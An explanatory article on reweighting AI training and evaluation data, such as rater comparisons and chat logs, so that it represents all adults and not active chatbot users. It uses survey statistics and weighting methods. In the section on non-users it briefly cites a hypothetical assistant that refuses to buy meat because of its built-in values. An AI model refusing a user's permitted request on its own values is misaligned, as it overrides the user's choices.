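# Reweighting AI training and evaluation data to represent the general population instead of active users

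## How data from active users comes to differ from the population

Reweighting counts some records in a dataset more than others so that the dataset resembles a population it covers unevenly. Pollsters have done this for decades. If too few young men answer the phone, each one who does counts as more than one person. Developers of AI chatbots face a similar problem because they adjust their models using the behaviour and judgments of users or paid raters, and both groups differ from the general public.

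Developers train models on preference data and interaction data, and score them on evaluation sets. Preference data are records of which of two or more model responses a rater judged better. A rater is anyone whose judgments the developer records, whether a user or a paid annotator. Interaction data are logs of what users ask, how they respond and which feedback buttons they press. An evaluation set is a fixed collection of prompts or questions, often with human judgments attached. The target population is the group of people a developer wants all these data to represent, such as all adults in a country.

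### How a model learns from comparisons

Suppose a rater reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks one. The standard way to learn from many such picks begins with a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, r, for how good the response is. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in the 1950s for ranking things from paired comparisons, links the numbers to the picks:

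P(rater picks A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by 1, and 88% when A leads by 2. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded picks as closely as possible. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot itself to produce responses that score high.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model and adjusts the chatbot on the comparisons directly. Call the response the rater chose W and the other one L. For each comparison, training reduces

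loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(W)/π₀(W)) − log(π(L)/π₀(L)) ] )

Here π(W) is the probability that the chatbot in training gives to W, π₀(W) is the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives to W, and β is a constant that sets how closely training keeps the chatbot to that copy. The loss falls when the chatbot favours the chosen response over the rejected one more strongly than the copy does.

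Neither formula has a term for who the rater was. Developers usually sum or average over comparisons, so a person who supplies two hundred counts two hundred times as much as a person who supplies one, and a person who supplies none does not count. In an invented example, 70% of younger raters and 20% of older raters prefer A. If younger raters supply 90% of the comparisons, A wins 65% of the time and the best-fitting r(A) − r(B) is +0.62. If each group supplies half, A wins 45% of the time, the difference is −0.20, and the chatbot learns to give B, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The HUMAINE study, which compared chatbots, found that people's preferences do differ by age.

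### From the population to daily users

A chatbot's data comes from the people who remain after a series of steps. Part of the population tries AI, some of those people become regular users, some regular users become heavy users, and a few users rate the responses they get. Someone who drops out at one step is missing from every later one, so if older people drop out at a higher rate at several steps, the losses multiply.

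The early steps are well measured in the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults that Pew Research Center ran from 17 to 23 February 2026. Pew recruits its standing survey panel by random sampling, which matters because people who sign themselves up for online surveys tend to be comfortable online already. In the survey, 49% of adults said they ever use AI chatbots. The other half are non-adopters, people who do not use chatbots, whether by choice or because they lack access or skill. Pew's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) breaks the figures down by age.

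| Age | Ever use chatbots | Use them daily | Several times a day or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 21% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 23% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 13% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 4% |
| All adults | 49% | 24% | 16% |

Age affects both whether people use chatbots and how often. Adults under 30 are 2.9 times as likely as those 65 and over to use a chatbot at all, 4.4 times as likely to use one daily, and about five times as likely to use one several times a day. Among chatbot users, 47% of those under 30 and 56% of people in their thirties and forties use one daily, compared with 30% of those 65 and over.

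The choice of which step to measure matters even more clearly for gender. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that 50% of men and 47% of women ever use chatbots. That gap has nearly closed since 2024, when the figures were 39% and 28%, though the comparison is a little rough because the 2024 question was worded differently and went only to people who had heard of chatbots. But 27% of men use chatbots daily, compared with 20% of women. If the population had equal numbers of men and women, men would make up about 52% of all chatbot users and 57% of daily users, so a developer who checked only the first figure would see little to correct.

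The term active user, meaning a person who currently uses a given AI system and so can leave data in it, therefore needs a stated threshold and a stated system. Each developer has its own users, so weights that suit one company's logs will not suit another's. Pew found that 10% of adults under 30 used Claude, compared with 1% of those 65 and over. Use of Microsoft's Copilot fell proportionally much less between the same groups, from 17% to 10%. Men were about twice as likely as women to use Claude, while the same share of men and women used ChatGPT.

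Chatbot use also rises with income, from 41% of lower-income adults to 49% of middle-income and 66% of upper-income adults, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Among Asian adults, 70% use chatbots, compared with 46% to 49% of White, Hispanic and Black adults, but the survey represents only Asian adults who speak English. Use barely differs by party, at 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats, including those who lean toward each party.

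Many people who don't use chatbots stay away mainly for reasons other than access. In *Why don't people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked non-users about five possible reasons. Sixty per cent said lack of interest was a major reason, 54% concern about their personal information, 45% distrust of the answers' accuracy, 29% not knowing how to use a chatbot, and 3% fear of what others would think. Only 5% thought they were very or extremely likely to start in the next twelve months, while 67% thought it unlikely, including 40% who said it was not at all likely. Waiting for everyone to become a user is therefore unlikely to solve the problem soon. Someone who stays away out of distrust may also judge a chatbot's answers differently from a user of the same age, and weighting by age would not correct for that difference.

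Data from active users is not necessarily more favourable to AI than the general population is. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots, but they are also the most pessimistic about AI. 48% of them expect it to affect society negatively over the next twenty years, compared with 35% of people 65 and over, who are more often unsure. Giving older people more weight could therefore make a dataset's views on this question less negative. Knowing which groups are overrepresented is a poor guide to the direction in which opinions are skewed, so that direction has to be measured.

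### What the developers' own counts add

Logs consist of messages, so heavy users make up a larger share of them than they would of a survey, which counts people. The fullest account of a large chatbot's users is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming. It estimated that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reported from the study that people aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the 2.6 billion daily messages, in an analysis that left out minors.

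The early gender gap among ChatGPT users had closed by mid-2025. In early 2023, roughly 80% of weekly users had typically male names. *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's summary of the study, reports that typically feminine names made up 37% of classifiable names in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025, and describes adoption as "resembling the general adult population". That description is fair for gender, but it is badly wrong for the ages of the people producing the data.

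More recent counts show a very large but shrinking age skew. OpenAI now publishes regular statistics under the name Signals, and Thrive Agency (2026), a marketing firm, reproduces the worldwide age table. In March 2026, people aged 18 to 24 sent 30.3% of messages and those aged 25 to 34 sent 35.8%, so two thirds came from people under 35. People 65 and over sent 2.4%, up from 1.9% in April 2025, although roughly one adult in seven worldwide is that old. For July 2025, the table gives 32.3% for ages 18 to 24, whereas the earlier study gives nearly half for an age band one year wider. The extra year can hardly explain that difference. The size of the skew is therefore uncertain, but neither source puts older people anywhere near their share of the population.

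The makeup of ChatGPT's users is still changing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT and that people over 35 send a growing share of messages in almost every country, with rises of more than ten percentage points within a year in France and Czechia. Any weights a developer computes from such data therefore become outdated. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, so the logs overrepresent established users.

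All of this relies on limited information about who the users are. According to the notes to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026, updated in October), the age figures cover only users who reported an age, the company infers gender from first names because it does not collect it, and the data exclude business accounts. The statistics also don't include income or education, so they can't be used to weight the logs by either.

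Outside the United States the age skew can be steeper. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI says 18 to 24-year-olds account for nearly 50% of ChatGPT usage*, reports OpenAI's figures for India, where people aged 18 to 24 send nearly half of messages and people under 30 send 80%. People aged 18 to 24 make up well under a quarter of India's adults. A later study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), examined conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that younger users concentrated on education and programming, while older users shifted towards finance, content creation and religion. A log with too few older people therefore underrepresents those subjects, and grading its responses carefully doesn't correct this.

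### Who presses the feedback buttons

Most users never give the developer feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in a coding assistant Google provides to its engineers. Over nine weeks, 372 engineers held about 6,300 conversations containing 36,000 turns. They rated about 200 turns, or 0.6%, in some 120 conversations. Even if every rated conversation came from a different engineer, two thirds of them never pressed either button. The researchers had already excluded anyone with ten or fewer requests, a cutoff they based on median use.

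Developers can instead look for feedback in what users write. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the sentiment of each follow-up message and found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, thirteen times the share covered by the feedback buttons. But negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in 1.25% of user messages and suggests the figure is low because satisfied users often just end the conversation. Written feedback therefore over-represents dissatisfied users.

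Other feedback signals select for different users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on the heart emoji that users can attach to a response, a signal chosen partly because it tracks whether people keep coming back. That makes commercial sense, but it also ties the training to the tastes of those who stay. The evidence that feedback from logs improves a model is mixed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined two collections of real conversations and found that the content of users' written feedback helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

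### Paid raters

Hiring people to compare responses avoids the dependence on clicks but selects people in other ways. A person has to hear of the work, sign up, pass any screening and find the pay worth the time. All of this happens online, and it filters out non-adopters very effectively.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports a survey of 960 participants from Prolific, a platform where people do studies and online tasks for money. The participants were not rating responses for a developer, but raters often come from the same kind of platform. In the survey, 93% used generative AI tools and 6.5% did not. The sample was not especially young. It included 115 people aged 65 or over, of whom 107, also 93%, used generative AI. Pew's figure for chatbot use at that age is 23%. "Generative AI tools" is a wider category than chatbots, but only 38% of older Americans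 say they read AI summaries in search results. A developer could fill every age quota on such a platform and still hear from hardly any of the older people who do not use AI.

### Whose opinions the models reflect

Researchers noticed that language models' answers differed from the population's before they had good figures on the causes. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared the distribution of each model's answers to multiple-choice questions from Pew's opinion surveys with the distributions for demographic groups in the United States. The mismatch was about as large as the divide between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and it persisted when the researchers prompted a model to answer as a member of a particular group. Widowed people and people aged 65 and over were among the groups the models reflected worst.

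Stanford HAI's *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), a policy brief on the same work, reports that models trained with human feedback were less representative than those trained without it. This is consistent with the idea that raters shift a model towards their own opinions, but does not establish it. Feedback training also follows the developer's written instructions to raters, and the text a model learned from beforehand has its own skews.

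Later work found a smaller gap by age, with large differences between models. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) asked five models how answers to the same kind of survey question would be distributed, and scored how well they matched the actual distribution, with higher scores being better. The average score was 85.1 for adults under 30 and 82.7 for those 65 and over. Claude 3.5 scored 92.5 and 92.1, while OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, scored 68.9 and 62.1. A calibration step raised the averages to 88.4 and 86.0 but did not change the gap between the age groups. All five models are old by now, and the test measures a narrow skill, since a model can accurately describe how retired people answer a poll and still write responses they dislike.

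The unevenness is easier to see between countries. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models matched public opinion most closely in countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile, and less closely in Myanmar and Egypt. Switching the prompt's language to steer a model towards a country's speakers worked in more than 82% of the 240 combinations of method, model and country that the researchers tried.

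## Choosing whom the data should represent

Weighting adjusts each group's share of the data to match its share of a target population. A developer has to choose that population before computing any weights and can't derive the choice from statistics. If 10% of a chatbot's raters are 65 or over, that is too few for a product meant to suit all adults and probably too many for one used mostly by students.

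### Four possible targets

The easiest target is the system's current users. The developer already has records of them, and reweighting only has to correct for some users leaving more data than others. There is also a principled case for this target. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) compares the developer to a fiduciary, someone like a trustee who must put a particular person's interests first. Here, the beneficiaries are users who have come to rely on an assistant the developer controls. *AI loyalty* (2020) also treats loyalty to the user as an aim, but concedes that the idea fits less well when a system serves a group whose members want different things.

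A developer planning for growth might want the data to represent expected future users, which requires a forecast. Non-users who told Pew they were very likely to start within a year make up only about 2.5% of all adults. Going by those answers, next year's users would look much like this year's. But stated intentions may be a poor guide when use grows as fast as it recently has among women.

A third target is everyone the system affects, although nobody has a list of these people. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from this group, which they call the "stakeholder population". It includes small children, for whom somebody else would have to answer. They argue that whenever raters disagree, developers already face the problems of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine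 many people's preferences into one decision. Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind take the same view in Nautilus' *Who should make the rules that govern AI?* (2023), but acknowledge that repeatedly gathering such views across the globe is an unsolved practical problem.

Official statistics count a country's adults by age, sex, education and region, so all adults are a practical substitute for everyone affected by an AI system, at least when the system affects most people. Choosing the world's adults instead changes the weights greatly. Americans are about one in twenty of the world's adults, while people in China and India together are more than a third. An average over all of them may not suit any single country.

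*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences should not be the target of alignment. It proposes aligning an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that all relevant stakeholders would negotiate and agree on. That might make preference data less important, but someone would still have to decide who the relevant stakeholders are.

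### Should people who do not use AI count?

Other people's use of AI also affects people who don't use it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) contrasts an assistant that gets its user's dinner reservation wrong, which harms only the user, with one that sends an email on the user's behalf, which can harm the recipient. *The Right to AI* (2025) points to systems that affect loans and university admissions, and argues on democratic grounds that the people affected should have a say. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) groups end users with companies and developers as "shareholders", and expects the most consequential misalignment where shareholders and the people affected are different people.

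Being affected by a system doesn't give someone a stake in every judgment about it. A person who never opens a chatbot has an interest in whether it will help a stranger harass them, but little in whether it answers in bullet points. Firm rules may also protect that person better than counting their preferences in the data. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which counts both users and non-users as part of society, makes a related point about privacy, that people have rights and it may be wrong to weigh those against a user's convenience. This is a good reason to limit what non-adopters' preferences decide, but the data should still represent them. Someone has to write the rules, and a developer who consults only users will hear mostly from the people the system helps rather than those it could be used to harm.

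Another reason to count non-adopters is that feedback from users alone can keep a product unsuited to everyone else. Suppose older people try a chatbot, find its answers hard to follow and leave. The next round of training data contains fewer of their judgments, the answers shift further towards what the remaining users prefer, and the next older person to try it has even less reason to stay. But the reasons non-users gave Pew suggest that better answers would win over only some of them. Training might ease distrust of the answers' accuracy, but more non-users cited lack of interest or concern about personal information. The size of the effect is hard to establish because nobody observes how these people would have responded to a different product.

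One objection to counting non-adopters is that tuning a model to people who will never use it makes it worse for the people who do. This can happen. In the earlier invented example, B replaced A as the winner once younger and older raters had equal weight. If younger people also send 90% of the messages, most of the people who receive B would have preferred A. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* lists favouring society at the user's expense as a form of misalignment, along with favouring the user at society's expense.

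One experiment suggests that representing the general population may make a model only slightly worse for its users. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic trained a model on principles drawn up with input from the public, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes that model's performance as equivalent or even superior. But the public contributed general principles, and people may agree on those far more readily than on which of two answers is better. Developers therefore can't infer from the experiment how much worse reweighted comparisons would make a model for its users.

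Users can also switch away from an assistant they dislike, a protection that other people affected by it lack. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, argue that an assistant that refuses to buy meat because of its built-in values doesn't coerce its user as long as the user can easily switch to another assistant or shop without one. Someone who receives an AI-written rejection letter can't change which assistant the sender uses. The case for counting non-adopters is therefore strongest for systems whose effects extend well beyond their users, and for systems so dominant that they are hard to avoid. It is weak for a specialised tool with many competitors.

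### Separating values from facts

One possible compromise is to reweight judgments about values but not judgments about correctness. If one version of a program runs and the other crashes, which one is right doesn't depend on the makeup of the population, so giving more weight to people who can't read code would only add errors.

Steingrüber and Baum discuss Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns votes on a question that has a correct answer. If each of 101 voters is independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, that falls to about 2%. The majority's accuracy depends on how often voters are right and whether they make the same mistakes. Conitzer and colleagues therefore leave open whether experienced evaluators should count for more, although giving them more weight breaks the democratic rule that swapping two people's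 ballots must not change the result.

The split is harder to apply than it sounds. Conitzer and colleagues also expect varied input to give more accurate feedback on factual questions, since a mixed group is less likely to miss something important. For example, a retired rater may notice that an answer about pensions leaves out the most important rule, while a younger rater may find the same answer clear and correct. Raters choosing the better of two answers also usually judge accuracy, tone and usefulness together, so a single choice can't be given a separate weight for accuracy.

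In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) distinguishes three categories: style, tone and level of detail; value-laden topics; and factual accuracy and harm to third parties. She wants the same standard for every user in the last category. A developer could follow her approach by asking raters which answer is correct and which they would rather have received, then applying population weights only to their responses to the second question. The user prompts being rated need weighting as well, since older and younger people ask about different subjects.

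### Counting messages, people or groups

Choosing a target population doesn't determine how much each member counts. In an invented dataset, 100 people rate three styles of answer, A, B and C. Twenty heavy users, all under 65, leave 50 ratings each and always favour A. The other 80 people leave five ratings each. Seventy of them are under 65, and 50 of those favour B while 20 favour C. The remaining ten are 65 or over, and nine favour C while one favours B.

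| How the developer counts | A | B | C | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each message equally | 71% | 18% | 10% | A |
| Each person equally | 20% | 51% | 29% | B |
| Each age group equally | 11% | 33% | 56% | C |

Counting messages makes sense if the aim is to make the average reply please its recipient. But it gives heavy users much more influence, since they supply a large part of most logs. Counting people gives each person one vote, but only among those who left data. Importance weights extend this principle to the target population. If people 65 and over are 20% of that population rather than 10%, B still wins, by 46% to 36%.

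C overtakes B only when older people have more than 29% of the weight, so a developer who weights the two groups equally is doing more than making the data representative. The result also depends on how the groups are drawn. If the developer splits the under-65s into three age bands with identical opinions, the older group's share of the weight drops from a half to a quarter, and B wins again. Weighting groups equally is most useful for checking how well a model serves each of them, and using it for training needs a separate justification.

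The result also depends on the voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules pick different winners from the same ballots. Training on comparisons implicitly applies such a rule. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a Bradley-Terry reward model with ample data and no limits on its scores ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the developer showed as well as on who judged them.

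### A fair share or a minimum standard

Under proportional representation, a minority that makes up 2% of the population gets 2% of the weight, which is often too little to change the result. Suppose model X satisfies 90% of the majority and 30% of the minority, while model Y satisfies 85% of the majority and 80% of the minority. X has the higher population average, 88.8% to 84.9%. A developer who wants to protect the worst-served group would choose Y, accepting a five-point loss for the majority in exchange for a fifty-point gain for the minority. The weighted average would favour Y only if the minority's weight rose above about 9%, more than four times its share of the population.

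Weighting groups by their share of the population doesn't guarantee that a model's answers will reflect those shares. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two groups that want opposite answers, one barely larger than the other. Without some constraint on training, the standard method produces a model that always gives the larger group's answer. The researchers propose that the probability of each answer should roughly match the share of people who rank it first. On a contested question, this seems fair over many conversations, but the person in any one conversation may get an answer that other people prefer.

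In an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argues that where egalitarian norms of justice apply to an AI system, they demand particular attention to its effects on the worst-off members of society. Preference data can't identify those people without further assumptions, because a comparison shows which response someone likes better, not how well either one serves them. Adding ten points to every score in one group's reward function leaves its predicted choices unchanged but can change which group has the lowest score. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores avoid this problem. They favour the plain average across people because they think unequal weights need strong justification.

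Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater isn't enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one split into two opposed camps, but two are, given some assumptions about the structure of preferences. A developer who cares about the worst-served group should therefore record which judgments came from the same person, and ideally also collect satisfaction ratings on a common scale. Even then, the worst-served group can be hard to identify when groups are small. A group that makes up 2% of a thousand raters has only twenty people, and the group with the lowest score may just be the one with the noisiest measurement.

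### When no single answer fits

Averaging users' preferences works poorly for some disagreements. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups of users, one that strongly wants long summaries, one that strongly wants short ones, and one that slightly prefers medium length. Average satisfaction is highest for the long or the short version, but training on comparisons favours the medium one, whose Borda score is ahead by 50.3% to 49.8%. This happens because comparisons record how often people prefer an option but lose most of the information about how strongly they prefer it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a study of the PRISM dataset of human feedback, concludes that combining such preferences in one reward model distributes the benefits unfairly across users. Reweighting can move the result closer to the population's average, but it will still be a compromise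 between users who want different things.

Personalisation avoids the compromise by giving different users different answers. Gârbacea reports that personalised models beat ordinary ones by 15–30% across the tasks of LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text. She warns that a model that knows a user's beliefs and weaknesses could manipulate that user or shield them from opposing views, and proposes that users should not be able to adjust facts or safety. Conitzer and colleagues consider building several AI systems for different groups. They note that this won't work for a government that needs one system for all its citizens, and that systems with competing goals may conflict.

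Personalisation is the better solution for matters of style. It helps non-adopters much less, because they have no history with the system to learn from. If they do start using it, their first answers will come from the default model, and they may stop if those answers are poor. A user's tastes also can't determine how the system should affect other people. Both cases still need a common standard, so developers still have to decide whom it should represent.

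Designs that make disagreement explicit also require that choice. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) fits a small reward model to each of many people and has a jury of these models vote on candidate answers. In a trial with simulated jurors holding the values of different centuries, both the makeup of the jury and the voting rule substantially affected the outcome. Freedman's condition is that the jury should represent the people affected by the decision, so designers must still choose a target population.

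### What the EU AI Act requires

For some systems, the law partly determines whom the data should represent. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the AI Act's rules on data for high-risk systems, as amended to July 2026. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as free of errors and as complete as possible for the system's intended purpose. Where applicable, the data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people "in relation to whom" the developer intends the system to be used. When recruiters use software to rank job applicants, those people are the applicants. The Act therefore comes closer to requiring data that represent the people a system affects than data that represent its active users.

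Developers must also take account of the places and settings where the system will operate, identify gaps in the data, and look for biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as in the feedback loop described above. They may combine several datasets to meet the standard, so a sample of people missing from the main dataset can count towards it. The article doesn't prescribe weights or specify how representative the data must be, and it leaves open the choice between proportional and worst-group aims.

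It also covers only high-risk systems, and a general chatbot doesn't become one just because many people use it. The duties are not yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

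## Computing the weights

To compute weights, a developer needs to know some attributes of each person in the data, such as age and education, and how common those attributes are in the target population. The categories in the two sources have to match. If a sign-up form offers the age band "45 to 60" and the official statistics count people aged 50 to 64, the developer can't compare the two. *Introduction to Mister P*, a tutorial on survey adjustment, uses a survey that offered "Middle Eastern" as an ethnicity. The census data had no such category, so everyone who chose it had to go into "Other". Developers can avoid these mismatches by copying the official categories when they write the form.

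### Why weighting works

Let x stand for a person's recorded attributes, p(x) for the share of the target population with those attributes, and q(x) for their share of the people in the data. The importance weight is

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

A group that makes up 20% of the population and 10% of the data gets a weight of 2. Now let y be a judgment, equal to 1 if a person prefers response A and 0 if not, and let m(x) be the average of y among people in the data with attributes x. The weighted average over the data is

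Σ q(x) · w(x) · m(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · m(x) = Σ p(x) · m(x)

where the sums run over all values of x. The q(x) cancel, so each group's average counts in proportion to the group's share of the population.

The result equals the population's true average under two assumptions. The first, overlap, is that every kind of person in the target population has some chance of appearing in the data. Where q(x) is zero, the weight is undefined and there are no judgments to apply it to. The second, no selection on unobserved traits, is that people in the data judge the same way, on average, as people outside it with the same recorded attributes. The data can't confirm this second assumption because it contains no judgments from the people left out.

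The method comes from survey sampling. In *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (1952), Horvitz and Thompson proposed estimating a population total by dividing each sampled person's answer by their known chance of selection, π, and adding up the results. Someone with a one-in-a-hundred chance of selection represents a hundred people. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* calls 1/π the design weight.

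A chatbot developer doesn't set these chances and has to estimate them. Suppose a share π(x) of people with attributes x end up in the data, and a share π̄ of the whole population does. Then q(x) = p(x) · π(x) / π̄, and the importance weight becomes

w(x) = π̄ / π(x)

This is the design weight multiplied by a constant, which makes the weights average 1 across the people in the data.

In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira applied the same ratio to fitting models, multiplying each training example's term in the log likelihood by p(x)/q(x). He was addressing covariate shift, where a model's inputs in use are distributed differently from its training inputs but the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. Under covariate shift, weighting matters mainly when the model is too simple to fit every group well. With enough data, a flexible model given each rater's age could learn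 what older raters prefer even if they were a small minority. But an ordinary reward model isn't given the rater's age, so the weights determine whose preferences its scores mostly reflect.

### Weights by age for American chatbot users

Suppose the target population is all American adults, the data come from a random sample of chatbot users, and age is the only recorded attribute. The population counts, for July 2024, come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Annual Estimates of the Resident Population by Single Year of Age* (2025), and the usage rates come from Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans 50 and older don't use chatbots* (2026).

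| Age | Share of adults | Use chatbots | Share of chatbot users | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 20.2% | 66% | 27.2% | 0.74 |
| 30–49 | 33.6% | 61% | 42.0% | 0.80 |
| 50–64 | 23.3% | 42% | 20.0% | 1.16 |
| 65 and over | 22.9% | 23% | 10.8% | 2.12 |

Multiplying each group's share of adults by its usage rate and adding the results gives an overall rate of 48.9%, close to the 49% Pew reports. Each group's weight is this overall rate divided by the group's own usage rate. Dividing the group's share of adults by its share of users gives the same weight, apart from rounding. A user aged 65 or over counts 2.9 times as much as one under 30.

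Suppose that 70% of the youngest group prefer response A, as do 60%, 50% and 30% of the successively older groups. Weighting lowers the overall share who prefer A from 57% to 53%. The change is small relative to the 40-percentage-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups because people 65 and over make up less than a quarter of adults.

The weights depend a lot on which users produced the data. If only daily users leave judgments, Pew's rates for daily use apply, and the weight for people 65 and over rises from 2.1 to 3.4. Errors in the usage rates also change the weights. If the true rate for the oldest group were 20% instead of 23%, its weight would be 2.4, and if it were 26%, the weight would be 1.9. Errors in the population shares matter much less. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026) puts people 65 and over at 24% of adults in July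 2025, which would lower their weight by less than 0.05, to 2.11. The two sources also cover slightly different populations, since Pew surveys only adults living outside institutions, while the Census Bureau's figures include residents of nursing homes and prisons.

These weights apply to people, but training data consist of records, so a developer who wants each person to count according to their weight has to divide it by the number of records that person left. If a 70-year-old left ten comparisons and a 25-year-old left forty, each of the 70-year-old's comparisons gets a weight of 0.212 and each of the 25-year-old's gets 0.0185. All the weights can then be multiplied by a common factor so that they average 1 again, which doesn't change any weighted average.

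### Post-stratification on every combination

Age weights correct only for age. If the older users in the data are mostly graduates, weighting them up also increases the weighted share of graduates. Post-stratification can fix this by dividing people into strata, groups defined by one or more attributes, such as men aged 65 and over without a degree. The developer then weights each person by their stratum's share of the population divided by its share of the data. If older men without degrees are 7% of adults but only 20 of 1,000 raters, or 2%, each of the 20 gets a weight of 3.5.

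Post-stratification is the best choice when official statistics count every combination of attributes and each stratum has at least a few dozen people in the data. It corrects for combinations of attributes as well as for each attribute separately. But each added attribute multiplies the number of strata. The tutorial *Introduction to Mister P* uses 50 states, six age groups, two genders, four ethnic groups and five levels of education, which makes 12,000 strata for a survey of 5,000 people, so most strata are empty. A developer can merge similar strata until none is empty, but must then assume that the people in a merged stratum appear in the data at about the same rate or judge in about the same way.

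### Raking to separate totals

A developer often knows how many people are in each age group and how many have a degree, but not how many are in each combination of the two. Raking adjusts the weights to match one attribute, then the next, and repeats this until all of them match at once. In an invented set of 1,000 raters, 700 are under 50 and 600 have degrees. In the Census figures, 54% of adults are under 50. Suppose that 35% have degrees. The targets per 1,000 people are then 540 under 50 and 460 aged 50 or over for age, and 350 with degrees and 650 without for education.

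| Step | Under 50, degree | Under 50, no degree | 50 and over, degree | 50 and over, no degree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raters | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Round 1, after age | 309 | 231 | 307 | 153 |
| Round 1, after education | 176 | 391 | 174 | 259 |
| Round 2, after age | 167 | 373 | 185 | 275 |
| Round 2, after education | 166 | 374 | 184 | 276 |
| Weight per rater | 0.42 | 1.25 | 0.92 | 2.76 |

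The first step multiplies the weights of both younger groups by 540/700 and those of both older groups by 460/300. The ages now match the target, but 615 of every 1,000 weighted raters have degrees instead of 350. The second step multiplies the graduates' weights by 350/615 and the others' by 650/385. This corrects education but raises the number of raters under 50 to 567, above the target of 540. A second round repeats both steps with much smaller corrections, after which age and education both match their targets to within a tenth of a percentage point.

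Published surveys use the same method with more attributes. Soler, in *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys*, describes raking the blood donors in a large American election survey. Men were 53% of the donors in the survey but 46% in blood centres' records, so the first adjustment multiplied every man's weight by 46/53, or 0.87. Soler cycled through the attributes until every group was within 0.2% of its target, and capped the weights to limit the influence of any single respondent.

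Raking needs only one total per category, and those totals can come from different sources, so it is the usual choice for a handful of attributes. But it doesn't change how the attributes are related within the data. In the example, older raters are more likely than younger ones to have degrees, and they still are after raking. Suppose that in the population the opposite is true, and 310 of every 1,000 adults are people over 50 without degrees. Raking produces only 276. If the developer knows the true total for a combination, they can add it as a raking target. For a survey in May 2026, Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) lists age by gender, education by age and race by education, among other pairs.

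Weights that make a whole dataset representative don't make every part of it representative. In Soler's survey, the ordinary weights gave Democratic candidates 48% of the vote among federal employees. Raking those employees to official statistics about the federal workforce raised the figure to 57%. A developer who weights all raters to the adult population and then looks only at those who write code may need a second set of weights for that group.

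### Calibration

Calibration is the general family to which raking belongs. It starts from initial weights dᵢ, which may all be 1, and looks for the closest set of new weights that reproduces the population totals. One common version, entropy balancing, chooses the weights wᵢ to

minimise Σ wᵢ · log(wᵢ / dᵢ), subject to Σ wᵢ · xᵢ = the population total of x for every attribute

When all the attributes are categories, this gives the same weights as raking. Unlike simple raking, it can also match averages of numbers, such as years of schooling or hours spent online, so it is the better choice when splitting a number into bands would lose too much information.

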